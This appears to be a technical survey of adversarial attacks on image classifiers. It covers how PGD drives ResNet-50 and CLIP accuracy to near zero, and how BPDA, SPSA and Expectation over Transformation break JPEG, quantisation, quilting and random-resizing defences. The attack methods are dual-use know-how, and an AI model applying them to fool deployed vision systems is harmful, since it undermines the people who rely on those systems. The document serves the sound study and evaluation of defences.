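Under PGD-10, the ResNet-50 still classifies 83 images correctly, more than the 50 for the classifier that always predicts "goldfish". Only the two longer attacks bring the number below 50, to 26 and 18.

Under attack, a trained network can do worse than the 0.1% accuracy of a classifier that ignores the image, because the attacker knows the true label and can look for an image that the network gets wrong. Suppose a classifier picks a label by scrambling the pixel values, so that any two images get unrelated labels, however similar they look. Before any attack, it is right for one image in 1,000. If the attacker may swap the image for just one other image within the budget, the classifier withstands the attack only if it labels both correctly, which has a probability of one in a million.

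The effect is easier to see when there are only two possible answers. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, on deciding which of two pictures looks more like a third. Guessing would be right half the time, and three of the undefended CLIP models agreed with human judgements 85% to 87% of the time. When Croce and colleagues altered the third picture by up to 4 levels, all three models fell to 0.0%. Their answers still carried information, because someone who knew about the attack could have taken the opposite of each one and been right nearly every time.

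An attack can reduce a network's accuracy to almost zero even on a task the network is bad at. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) tested the original CLIP on PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes (tissue with and without a tumour). CLIP had 52% accuracy before the attack, hardly better than guessing. Ten steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 1$ reduced it to 0.08%.

### How many images the test needs

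Under PGD-100, the model classified 18 of the 50,000 validation images correctly. To generalise from this count to other photographs of the same kind, we have to treat the validation set as a sample. The 95% interval for accuracy is then roughly 0.02% to 0.06%, which is below chance by more than sampling error could explain. The same holds for PGD-50, with an interval of about 0.03% to 0.08%. For PGD-10 the interval is 0.13% to 0.21%, which is clearly above chance.

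A test on 1,000 images can't settle this, even if the classifier gets every one of them wrong. If the true accuracy is $p$, the probability of no correct answers in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ of about $3/n$:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.3\%.$$

That is three times chance level. The "goldfish" classifier would get no correct answers in 37% of random samples of this size, because those samples would contain no goldfish. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no correct answers.

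Many published tests fall between these sizes. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training and testing robust vision models, measures ordinary accuracy on all 50,000 validation images but accuracy under AutoAttack on 5,000. With 5,000 images, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for a model near 50%, which is small enough for most comparisons between defences. But a model whose true accuracy is 0.036% would typically get about two of the 5,000 right, and the upper limit on its accuracy would then be 0.13%, which is above chance. Showing that a model is below chance therefore takes nearly the full validation set. Whether the undefended model's accuracy under attack is 0.04% or 0.2% hardly matters for judging a defence, and 1,000 images are enough to show that the attack works.

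### Smaller budgets

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ instead of testing at a single budget, because they found that which of two defences does better can change with the budget or the number of attack steps. For an attack like PGD, which takes $\epsilon$ as an input, they use binary search to find the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the attack succeeds on each image. The accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose smallest successful $\epsilon$ is larger than that budget.

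No single natural model in these tests has figures for the whole range from 4 to below 1, but several models together show its shape:

| ε | Natural model | Attack | Accuracy on ImageNet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Three CLIP models | First two attacks of AutoAttack | 0.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| 2 | The same three | The same | 0.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| 2 | ResNet-50 | PGD-100 | 0.036% | Shafahi and colleagues |
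| 1 | Original CLIP | PGD-10 | 1.15% | Xing and colleagues |
| 0.15 | ResNet-50 | Boundary-following attack | 37.0% | Brendel and colleagues |

Most of the drop in accuracy happens with perturbations smaller than one level. If the ResNet-50 in the last row started from the usual 76%, an attacker who could change each value by at most 0.15 of a level made about half of its correct answers wrong. At $\epsilon = 2$ the attacker can change each value 13 times as much, so it is unsurprising that the model gets almost nothing right.

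Budgets below 1 are a little artificial because ordinary image files store whole numbers. A change of 0.15 of a level is lost when the attacker saves the picture, so it matters only if the attacker can feed decimal values straight into the network. The smallest change an 8-bit file can store is one level, and at $\epsilon = 1$ CLIP's accuracy is down to 1.15%.

Small budgets are still useful for judging the attack. At $\epsilon = 2$, a mediocre attack and an excellent one can look much the same on a natural model, because both fool it on nearly every image. Brendel and colleagues tuned PGD's settings, yet at 0.15 of a level it left the ResNet-50 with 51.0% accuracy, 14 points more than their own attack did. Near-zero accuracy on the natural model at $\epsilon = 2$ therefore confirms that an attack works, but not that it is strong enough for a harder target. To compare two attacks, a tester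 can lower $\epsilon$ until the natural model keeps about half its accuracy, as Brendel and colleagues did.

### Whether scale or pretraining helps

ResNet-50 is an old design, and Shafahi and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet alone. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. To classify ImageNet images with it, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a whippet", and picks the class whose text best matches the image. The similarity scores serve as logits, so PGD works on CLIP as it does on any other network.

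The three CLIP models that Croce and colleagues attacked were trained on even more data, about two billion captioned images from a collection called LAION-2B. Two were vision transformers, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a more modern design than ResNet-50. Their accuracies on unmodified ImageNet photographs were 66.1%, 70.1% and 71.8%, and all three fell to 0.0% at $\epsilon = 2$. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.0% means fewer than 25 correct answers in 50,000, or none in a sample of 1,000. Pretraining on over a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains therefore gave no useful robustness at this perturbation size.

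At $\epsilon = 1$, CLIP's accuracy under attack depends on the dataset. Xing and colleagues tested it on 16 datasets besides the one they used for fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 11.0% on STL10, which has ten broad classes such as animals and vehicles, but only 0.02% on a dataset of car models and zero on a dataset of aircraft models. This fits the earlier argument about whippets and Italian greyhounds, since nearly every car model closely resembles another. Similarity between classes can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy fell to 0.74% on CIFAR-10, which also has ten broad classes. At $\epsilon = 4$ the choice of dataset hardly matters, as the average accuracy over the 16 datasets was 0.09%.

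Further training on unmodified images didn't help either. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy at $\epsilon = 1$ fell from 1.15% to 0.93%.

Räber and colleagues concluded that, among classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the vision transformer was less robust than ResNet-50. On Imagenette at $\epsilon = 4$, ten attack steps left the transformer with 4% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 6%, which is weak evidence for a real difference. ResNet-50 still had 2% accuracy at $\epsilon = 12$, where an undefended network should have 0%, so ten steps were probably too few to find every error. The comparison may mostly reflect how quickly the attack progresses on each network.

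Some evidence suggests that scale helps with other kinds of image changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2%, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13.4%. But these attacks were random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, none of which use the network's gradients. A model that gets better at recognising noisy or stylised photographs can still be made to misclassify almost any image by changing each pixel by at most 2 levels.

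The CLIP results show that a modern architecture and a huge training set are not enough to make a model robust. The architecture doesn't prevent robustness, though, since *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists an adversarially trained ConvNeXt with 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 4$. The CLIP results leave open whether much larger models would be more robust. The largest undefended model that Croce and colleagues attacked was a vision transformer with roughly 300 million parameters, which they tested on the two-choice task, where it also fell to 0.0% at $\epsilon = 4$.

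## Attacking defences that block gradients with JPEG, quantisation or image quilting

PGD uses information about how the loss changes when a pixel changes. A defender can remove this information by putting a step with no useful derivative in front of the network, such as rounding every pixel value. PGD then fails, even if the defended model still mislabels many images altered within the perturbation limit.

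Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) proposed the best-known defences of this kind in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. They put a transformation $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, so the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. They wrote that $g$ should ideally be complex, non-differentiable and possibly random, because this makes an attack hard even for somebody who knows both $f$ and $g$.

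### The five transformations

Guo and colleagues tested five versions of $g$:

- **Cropping and rescaling** cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels out of the 224 by 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions.
- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each pixel value to 3 bits, which leaves 8 possible values instead of 256.
- **JPEG** compresses the image at quality 75 out of 100 and decompresses it again.
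- **Total variation minimisation** drops each pixel value with probability 0.5 and reconstructs a smooth image from the rest.
- **Image quilting** rebuilds the image out of 5 by 5 patches taken from unattacked photographs.

Total variation minimisation looks for an image $z$ that agrees with the input on the values it kept (where the mask $X$ is 1) and varies as little as possible between neighbouring pixels:

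$$\min_z\ \|X \odot (z - x)\|_2 + 0.03 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

TV adds up the differences between adjacent rows and columns. Faint, scattered changes add a lot to that sum, so the solution tends to smooth them away. (The formula in the paper has $1-X$ where this one has $X$, which would compare the images on the dropped values. With a dropout of 0.5 it makes no difference.)

Quilting uses a database of a million patches from the ImageNet training set. For each position on a grid, it finds the patches closest to the one in the input, picks one, and joins neighbouring patches along the least visible seam. In the first experiments it always picked the nearest patch, and in later ones it chose at random among the ten nearest. Every pixel in the result comes from the database, but the attacker still influences which patches the algorithm picks.

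### What the transfer test measured

In their grey-box test, Guo and colleagues ran four non-targeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, then applied a transformation to the resulting images and measured the network's accuracy on them. Without a transformation, the attacks nearly always succeeded. Cropping raised accuracy to 40–60%, and total variation minimisation or quilting raised it to 30–40%. The highest accuracy the network could reach was 76%.

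Training new networks on transformed images helped a lot. The network trained on quilted images withstood 80–90% of the attacks, but the attack images still came from the ordinary network.

None of this shows that the defended model is hard to fool, because the attacker worked on $f$ while the defender uses $f(g(x))$. Uesato and colleagues point out that even a perfect attack on $f$ might not produce an image that fools $f(g(x))$.

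Guo's own results show how much an attack's success depends on the network used to compute the adversarial images, even when the attacker ignores the quilting step. The quilting-trained network kept 64–66% accuracy on images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 31–40% on images computed on the quilting-trained network itself at the same perturbation size.

Räber and colleagues defended a vision transformer with JPEG at several quality settings and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked it at $\epsilon = 8$, first without including JPEG in the attack and then with gradients computed through a smooth approximation of JPEG.

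| JPEG quality | No attack | Attack ignores JPEG | Attack includes JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99.9% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 75 | 99.9% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| 25 | 99.8% | 56.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 92.5% | 4.8% |

When the attack includes JPEG, accuracy is below 5% at every quality setting. Heavier compression raises accuracy in the third column mostly because it makes the defended model less like the one under attack. A defender who relied on that column would choose quality 10 and report 92.5% robust accuracy.

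Guo and colleagues criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle by making assumptions about the attacker, but they kept the transformation secret from the attacker in their own tests. They expected non-differentiability and randomness to also stop an attacker who knew the transformation. They left attacks designed for their defences to future work, and two other teams published such attacks within months.

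### BPDA

By the chain rule, the gradient of the defended model is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla f(g(x)),$$

where the matrix $J_g(x)$ holds the derivatives of every transformed pixel with respect to every original one. If $g$ rounds pixel values, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the result. $J_g$ is then zero everywhere except at the rounding thresholds, where it doesn't exist, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

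Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real transformation forwards and replaces it with a differentiable stand-in only when computing the gradient. Since a defence of this kind has to keep the photograph recognisable, $g(x)$ is usually close to $x$, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, so

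$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

One step of PGD then works as follows:

1. Apply the real transformation to the current image $\hat{x}$.
2. Run the network on $g(\hat{x})$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that transformed image.
3. Use the gradient to change the untransformed image $\hat{x}$.
4. Clip $\hat{x}$ to within the budget and repeat.

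The forward pass must use the real $g$. If the identity replaced $g$ in both directions, the attack would target the undefended network, which would repeat the transfer test. Athalye and colleagues found that using a stand-in in both directions either failed completely or was many times less effective.

The identity is good enough because its slope of 1 matches the average slope of rounding to 3 bits, even though rounding has a slope of zero between thresholds. On the 0–1 scale, the eight allowed values are $1/7$ apart, or 36.4 levels out of 255. One of the seven thresholds between them lies at 127.5. A pixel value of 126 rounds to 109.3, but an attacker with $\epsilon = 2$ can raise it to 128, which rounds to 145.7. The attacker can raise a pixel value of 110 only to 112, which still rounds to 109.3, so changing it has no effect.

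If pixel values are spread evenly, the share that the attacker can push over a threshold in a chosen direction is the number of thresholds times the budget:

$$7 \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 5.5\%.$$

(Counting whole numbers gives the same answer, since 14 of the 256 possible values are close enough to a threshold.) Each of these pixels moves by $1/7$, so the average shift over all pixels is

$$7\epsilon \times \frac{1}{7} = \epsilon,$$

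exactly what the identity predicts. In an image with 150,528 values, about 8,260 can cross. If they all matter equally to the network, chance variation in that number is only about 1%. So the rounding leaves the attacker with as much total influence as before, but concentrated in fewer pixels.

The approximation is rougher on real photographs. A black background has pixel values near 0, and the first threshold is at 18.2, so at $\epsilon = 2$ the attacker can't change its quantised values. A jump of 36 levels may also be too large for the network to respond linearly. BPDA therefore often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

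The identity is a worse approximation of JPEG. JPEG splits the image into blocks, expresses each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. In most photographs, the amounts of the finest patterns are so small that they round to zero, so a small change to them has no effect. An attacker who treats JPEG as the identity wastes part of the perturbation budget on these patterns.

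*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared three stand-ins for JPEG in ten-step attacks on ImageNet at $\epsilon = 4$. Accuracy was 18.7% with the identity, 8.7% with a smooth version of JPEG, and 5.2% with a small network trained to imitate JPEG's output. All three attacks used the real JPEG, or something close to it, in the forward pass. A tester who had tried only the identity would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 13 points.

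A transformation can also be differentiable everywhere and still block PGD. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) replaced hard rounding with a smooth staircase and trained the network on noisy images. In the version plotted in the paper, the staircase has eight steps and an average slope of 1, but almost all of the rise happens within 0.01 of a threshold. The slope is below 0.006 for about 84% of pixel values, so an attacker who uses the true derivative gets almost no gradient from most pixels.

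Zheng and colleagues saw that this looked like hidden gradients and also ran BPDA. On ImageNet at $\epsilon = 4$, accuracy was 32.6% under 20-step PGD and 22.6% under BPDA. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8$ the gap was much bigger, with 78.0% under PGD and 34.4% under BPDA. The 22.6% on ImageNet is probably still too high. The same 20-step PGD left an undefended network with 6.0% accuracy at $\epsilon = 4$, when it should have been close to zero, which suggests that the attack was too short.

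### SPSA

Uesato and colleagues did without derivatives altogether. Their attack, SPSA, treats the defended model as a box that returns logits and estimates the gradient from how the loss changes when the image does. With $J$ for the margin loss, which the attacker wants to lower, each step goes like this:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ with an entry of $+1$ or $-1$ for every pixel value.
2. Run the complete defended model on $x + \delta v$ and on $x - \delta v$.
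3. Divide the difference in loss by $2\delta$ and multiply the result by $v$.
4. Do this for $n$ random vectors and average the results.
5. Move the image against the averaged estimate and clip it to the budget.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values and the loss is currently 1. The loss rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first value and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second, so the true gradient is $(3, -1)$, but the attacker doesn't know this. Let $\delta = 0.01$.

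| $v$ | $J(x+\delta v)$ | $J(x-\delta v)$ | Difference divided by 0.02 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(+1, +1)$ | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2 | $(2, 2)$ |
| $(+1, -1)$ | 1.04 | 0.96 | 4 | $(4, -4)$ |

Both estimates are wrong, and the first has the wrong sign for the second pixel. Their average, $(3, -1)$, is exactly right. The attacker lowers the first pixel's value and raises the second's.

Each pixel's estimate includes the effects of all the others with random signs, so the errors cancel when averaged over enough draws. With 150,528 values, this takes many more draws. If every entry of the gradient has the same size, the noise in one entry after 8,192 draws is still about 4.3 times the entry itself, and the estimated sign is right only 59% of the time. This is still accurate enough for an attack. Moving every value by $\epsilon$ according to the estimated signs would shift a linear model's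 output by about 18% of the maximum, so a step at $\epsilon = 2$ would have the same effect as a perfect attack at 0.37 levels. An undefended ResNet-50 loses about half its accuracy at less than half of that 0.37.

SPSA works on rounding because $\delta$ is large enough to move some pixels across a rounding threshold, so the attacker can measure jumps that the derivative misses. Uesato and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 without giving a unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 2.55 levels on the 0–255 scale. With 3-bit rounding, about 14% of evenly spread pixel values would then fall on different sides of a threshold in SPSA's two runs, which shift each pixel by $\delta$ in opposite directions.

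SPSA runs the model far more often than PGD does. Each draw takes two runs, so a step with 8,192 draws takes 16,384 runs, and the maximum of 100 steps takes about 1.6 million runs for a single image, compared with 200 passes for PGD-100. In many cases SPSA finished within ten steps, but that can still take over 100,000 runs.

SPSA is unreliable when it uses too few queries. On an undefended ResNet-50 at $\epsilon = 2$, with up to 300 steps on each of 100 images, it left 29% accuracy with 256 draws per step, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. If a new defence scored 29% against SPSA with 256 draws, that would not be evidence that the defence works, because a network without any defence scores the same.

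### Two different breaks

Uesato and colleagues attacked only JPEG at quality 75. They knew that Guo and colleagues had stronger defences, but chose JPEG because it showed particularly clearly how a test can miss errors. They repeated the transfer test by computing high-confidence adversarial examples on the undefended network with non-targeted PGD at $\epsilon = 2$, and accuracy with JPEG was 15% on these. Non-targeted SPSA at the same $\epsilon$ reduced accuracy to 0% on 1,000 images.

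Athalye and colleagues described an attack on each of the five transformations. For bit-depth reduction and JPEG, they used BPDA with the identity function. Cropping is random, so they averaged the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Total variation minimisation and quilting are random and non-differentiable, so they combined BPDA and EOT. With randomly chosen target classes, the attack on the strongest defence got every image classified as its target and reduced accuracy to 0%. In the transfer tests, the strongest defences had kept over 60% accuracy at the same perturbation size.

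| | Uesato and colleagues | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations attacked | JPEG only | All five |
| Goal | Any wrong label | A random target class |
| Budget | $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 2$ | Normalised $\ell_2$ of 0.01 |
| Method | SPSA | BPDA, EOT or both |
| Accuracy left | 0% | 0% for the strongest defence |

The budget in the right-hand column needs some care. Guo and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by dividing its $\ell_2$ norm by that of the image:

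$$\frac{\|x - x'\|_2}{\|x\|_2} = \frac{\text{root-mean-square change}}{\text{root-mean-square pixel value}}$$

Athalye and colleagues give the normalised size as 0.01, but they give two values for the root-mean-square change, 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in their table of results. The 0.05 can't be right, because pixel values on this scale are at most 1, so a normalised size of 0.01 means a root-mean-square change of at most 0.01. The 0.005 implies a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, which is normal for a photograph.

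The correction from 0.05 to 0.005 makes the break much more impressive, because it reduces the change from nearly 13 levels out of 255, which is visible noise, to only 1.3. The corrected size is also far smaller than the perturbations in most of Guo's tests, which went up to a normalised size of about 0.08.

The targeted result means that the defence also fails against non-targeted attacks at the same $\ell_2$ budget, but it doesn't fully establish whether the defence fails at $\epsilon = 2$. An $\ell_2$ attack can concentrate most of its change in a few pixels, some of which may change by more than 2 levels even if the root mean square is 1.3. Neither paper reports accuracy at $\epsilon = 2$ for cropping, bit-depth reduction, total variation minimisation or quilting, although it would be surprising if any of them withstood attacks of that size.

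Neither team attacked the combination that did best in Guo's transfer tests. It averaged predictions over cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting, and had about 71% accuracy with a larger network. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. BPDA and EOT should also work on this combination, because they can estimate each member's gradient, and the gradient of the average prediction is the average of those gradients.

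### Whether secret patches would save quilting

After speaking with Guo's team, Athalye and colleagues added a footnote saying that the defence may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. This is reasonable if the secret is something the defender can replace, like a cryptographic key. The algorithm and code are public, but a defender could draw a new set of a million patches and keep it private.

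Guo's data put a limit on how much a secret patch database could help. On the quilting-trained ResNet-50, an attacker who left out quilting reduced accuracy to 30.5% at a normalised perturbation size of 0.06. An attacker who knows about quilting but not the patches could run the same attack, so keeping the database secret can't hold accuracy above 30.5% at that size. At the smaller size of 0.01, the transfer tests don't rule out a much higher accuracy.

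An attacker could also draw several patch databases from the public ImageNet training set and look for a perturbation that works on all of them. It would have a good chance of working on the defender's patches too, because they come from the same photographs, but neither team tried this.

Keeping the patches secret hardly matters if the attacker can send images to the model, because SPSA needs only the model's outputs, which already reflect the defender's patches. The random choice among ten patches adds noise, but the attacker can average it out with more draws. Athalye and colleagues hold that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. The reply from Guo's team therefore applies mainly to attackers who can't query the model, or can't do so a million times.

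### Compression defences since 2025

Transfer tests of compression defences are still common enough to draw criticism in new papers. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026), which is about protecting the compressor itself, including its file sizes and image quality, criticises an earlier study for switching its defence on only after computing the attack. It calls this unrealistic because the designs of standard codecs are public, and it adds BPDA and a second adaptive attack. The oldest transformations are also still used as baselines. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares its method with 3-bit rounding and JPEG at quality 75, the settings that Guo and colleagues used.

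Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, avoid the problem of blocked gradients by letting the attacker change the image after compression. They conclude that compression makes classifiers easier to fool. On CIFAR-100, a one-step attack left 23.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 8.5% on JPEG-compressed ones. But the compressor can't remove a perturbation added after it has run, so this doesn't test compression as a defence. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Evans and colleagues describe the budgets as identical, yet their default settings give PGD five steps at $\epsilon = 2$ without JPEG and ten steps at about $\epsilon = 5$ with it.

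Some newer defences use learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to compress and reconstruct images. Räber and colleagues first tested two of them in April 2025 and included the codec in the attack. On Imagenette at $\epsilon = 2$, ResNet-50 kept 80% accuracy with a codec called ELIC and 64% with one called HiFiC, compared with 45% with JPEG. Compressing the image several times in a row seemed to work better still, and five rounds of JPEG kept accuracy over 90% at $\epsilon = 8$. However, these attacks had only ten steps, and each extra round makes the gradient harder to follow.

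*Keep It Real*, published that August by the same four researchers, overturned part of this. It showed that attacking repeated compression with gradients computed through fewer rounds lowered accuracy considerably, so most of the apparent gain had come from hiding the gradient. A longer attack of 400 steps also defeated single-round JPEG, reducing accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 71.0% to 1.4% at $\epsilon = 2$ and to 0.3% at $\epsilon = 4$.

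Their results for a learned codec called Hyperprior show why even 400 steps through the complete defence may not be enough. The network kept 79.1% accuracy at $\epsilon = 2$ and 77.8% at $\epsilon = 16$, hardly less than the 79.2% it had without an attack. A perturbation eight times as large should have done far more damage. When *Keep It Real*'s four researchers replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers, the attack did about as well, so the real gradient had been useless. BPDA then broke the defence in ten steps at $\epsilon = 4$:

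| Attack on Hyperprior at ε = 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD through the codec | 78.8% |
| Transfer from the undefended network | 48.8% |
| BPDA with the identity | 10.9% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the codec | 1.0% |

The transfer attack did not account for the codec but still did 30 points better than the white-box attack. This alone shows that the white-box attack was flawed.

One type of codec, CRDR, did better. Its realism setting controls how much its output looks like a natural photograph. At high realism, it adds plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed. Under 400-step PGD at $\epsilon = 2$, the network kept 36.9% accuracy with high realism and 19.6% with low realism. The high-realism accuracy had been 37.1% after 100 steps and 36.7% after 200, so this attack had converged. At $\epsilon = 4$, BPDA with either stand-in was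 a weaker attack than using the true gradient.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes the model robust. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because high realism also raises accuracy on unattacked images from 46.1% to 62.0%. That 16-point gain accounts for nearly all of the 17-point difference in accuracy under attack. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, though, 60% are still classified correctly under attack with high realism, compared with 42% with low realism.

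It is also unclear whether 36.9% is close to the true robust accuracy. The loss around attacked images varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, at both realism settings, so the codec makes gradients less reliable. The main BPDA tests used only ten steps, although BPDA often needs more than ordinary PGD, and nearly all of the attacks used cross-entropy. If the codec removed perturbations, it should also help networks that are already robust, but it lowered the accuracy of all 11 adversarially trained models tested. A longer attack with the imitation network, or SPSA with many draws, would be a better test of the 36.9%.

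## Attacking defences that randomise the image

Unlike JPEG compression, resizing an image lets gradients through, because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. A defence can still make attacks harder by choosing the new size at random, since the attacker then doesn't know which version of the image the network will receive.

### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed the best-known defence of this kind. The defence resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 square and fills the rest with zeros. An ordinary network then classifies the result without retraining.

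An image of size $r$ fits into the square at $332 - r$ positions from left to right and as many from top to bottom. With $j = 332 - r$, the number of possible patterns is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332-r)^2 = \sum_{j=2}^{33} j^2 = \frac{33 \cdot 34 \cdot 67}{6} - 1 = 12{,}528.$$

If all sizes are equally likely, some patterns are more likely than others. The largest size has only four positions, so each comes up on average once in 128 draws. The smallest has 1,089, so each comes up about once in 35,000.

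Xie and colleagues reasoned that an iterative attack tunes its changes to one exact network, so a small shift or rescaling of the image would make them fail. Their first test supports this. On images that all four of their networks classified correctly, an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), run on a plain Inception-v3 network, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Adding the random layers raised accuracy on the same attacked images to 96.9%.

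### The NIPS 2017 competition

The defence became well known through a competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin and colleagues report that teams entered 107 defences and 156 attacks, 65 of them targeted. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, choosing $\epsilon$ at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of 100, and then ran every defence on the resulting images. The attack programs had no access to the defences. A defence's score was its accuracy averaged over all attacks that had processed every image.

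Xie's team put the random layers in front of an adversarially trained network, narrowed the range of resized image sizes to 310–330 pixels, flipped the image half the time and averaged the predictions over 30 random draws.

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The winning denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
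| 24 | Rafael Moraes's entry | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | The adversarially trained network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Averaging over attacks hides serious failures. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted, so an attack that broke a defence completely lowered its score by at most 0.7 points. Targeted attacks counted as much as non-targeted ones, although they transferred so badly that each failed completely against at least one defence. If the organisers had ranked each defence by its score against the attack that damaged it most, the 24th-placed entry would have won.

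The competition is good evidence that random resizing helps against attackers who don't know about it, since resizing raised both the average and the worst-case accuracy of the same network. But nobody computed an attack on the defence itself, so we can't tell from the competition how well resizing works against attackers who do know about it.

### An attack on 21 patterns

Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the random layers. They wrote that the strongest attack would fool the classifier under all 12,528 patterns at once, but called this "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. Instead, they attacked 21 fixed patterns. Twenty of these used four image sizes from 299 to 323, each placed in the four corners and the centre. The last was an image of size 331 that fills the square, which never occurs in the defence because its sizes stop at 330. A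 random draw at test time has about a 0.3% chance of matching one of the other twenty.

They tested this on 500 images, with these results for Inception-v3:

| Attack | Accuracy on the 21 patterns | Accuracy on random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One step, ε = 2 | 37.3% | 41.2% |
| One step, ε = 10 | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool (iterative) | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| C&W (iterative) | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The 32.8% is the lowest measured accuracy for Inception-v3 with the defence, and it comes from Goodfellow's one-step attack. The same attack left a 101-layer ResNet with 21.7%. The two iterative attacks fooled the network on nearly all the patterns they had used, but did much worse than the one-step attack on new patterns.

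This is overfitting, as when a model memorises a small training set. The attacker can adjust 268,203 pixel values and has to fool the classifier on only 21 patterns, so there are many solutions, and most of them depend on the exact alignment of the pixels. In a smaller experiment, Xie and colleagues allowed only four positions, one pixel apart, and attacked three of them. C&W reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.8% on those three, but accuracy on the fourth was 70.2%.

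The choice of attacks further weakened the evaluation. DeepFool and C&W search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so their images may be only just misclassified, and a slight shift can restore the correct label. Xie and colleagues didn't try PGD, which keeps raising the loss for as long as the budget allows.

The full attack was possible, but very slow. Running PGD-100 on all 12,528 patterns at every step would take about 1.25 million forward and backward passes per image, which is of the same order as the 1.6 million model runs that SPSA can need for one image. A method that needed much less computation was also available.

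### Expectation over Transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) developed Expectation over Transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to fool classifiers with real objects, whose angle and lighting change from one photograph to the next. They 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make an ImageNet classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier classified the turtle as a rifle 82 times, as some other wrong class 16 times and as a kind of turtle twice.

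Against a randomised defence, the attacker treats the defence's transformation $t$ in the same way. For a non-targeted attack, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\ell(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y)\big],$$

where $T$ is the defence's distribution of transformations. PGD needs the gradient of this average. For random resizing, the average is a weighted sum of 12,528 losses, with weights $p_t$ that don't depend on the image. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

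$$\nabla_x \sum_t p_t\, \ell(f(t(x)), y) = \sum_t p_t\, \nabla_x \ell(f(t(x)), y).$$

The right-hand side is itself an average, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample. Each step then goes like this:

1. Draw $k$ transformations at random.
2. Apply each one to the current image, run the network and compute the gradient with respect to the original pixels.
3. Average the $k$ gradients.
4. Move every pixel value by the sign of its average, clip to the budget, and repeat with new draws.

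Drawing new transformations at every step is essential. An attacker who kept the first $k$ would be repeating the 21-pattern attack.

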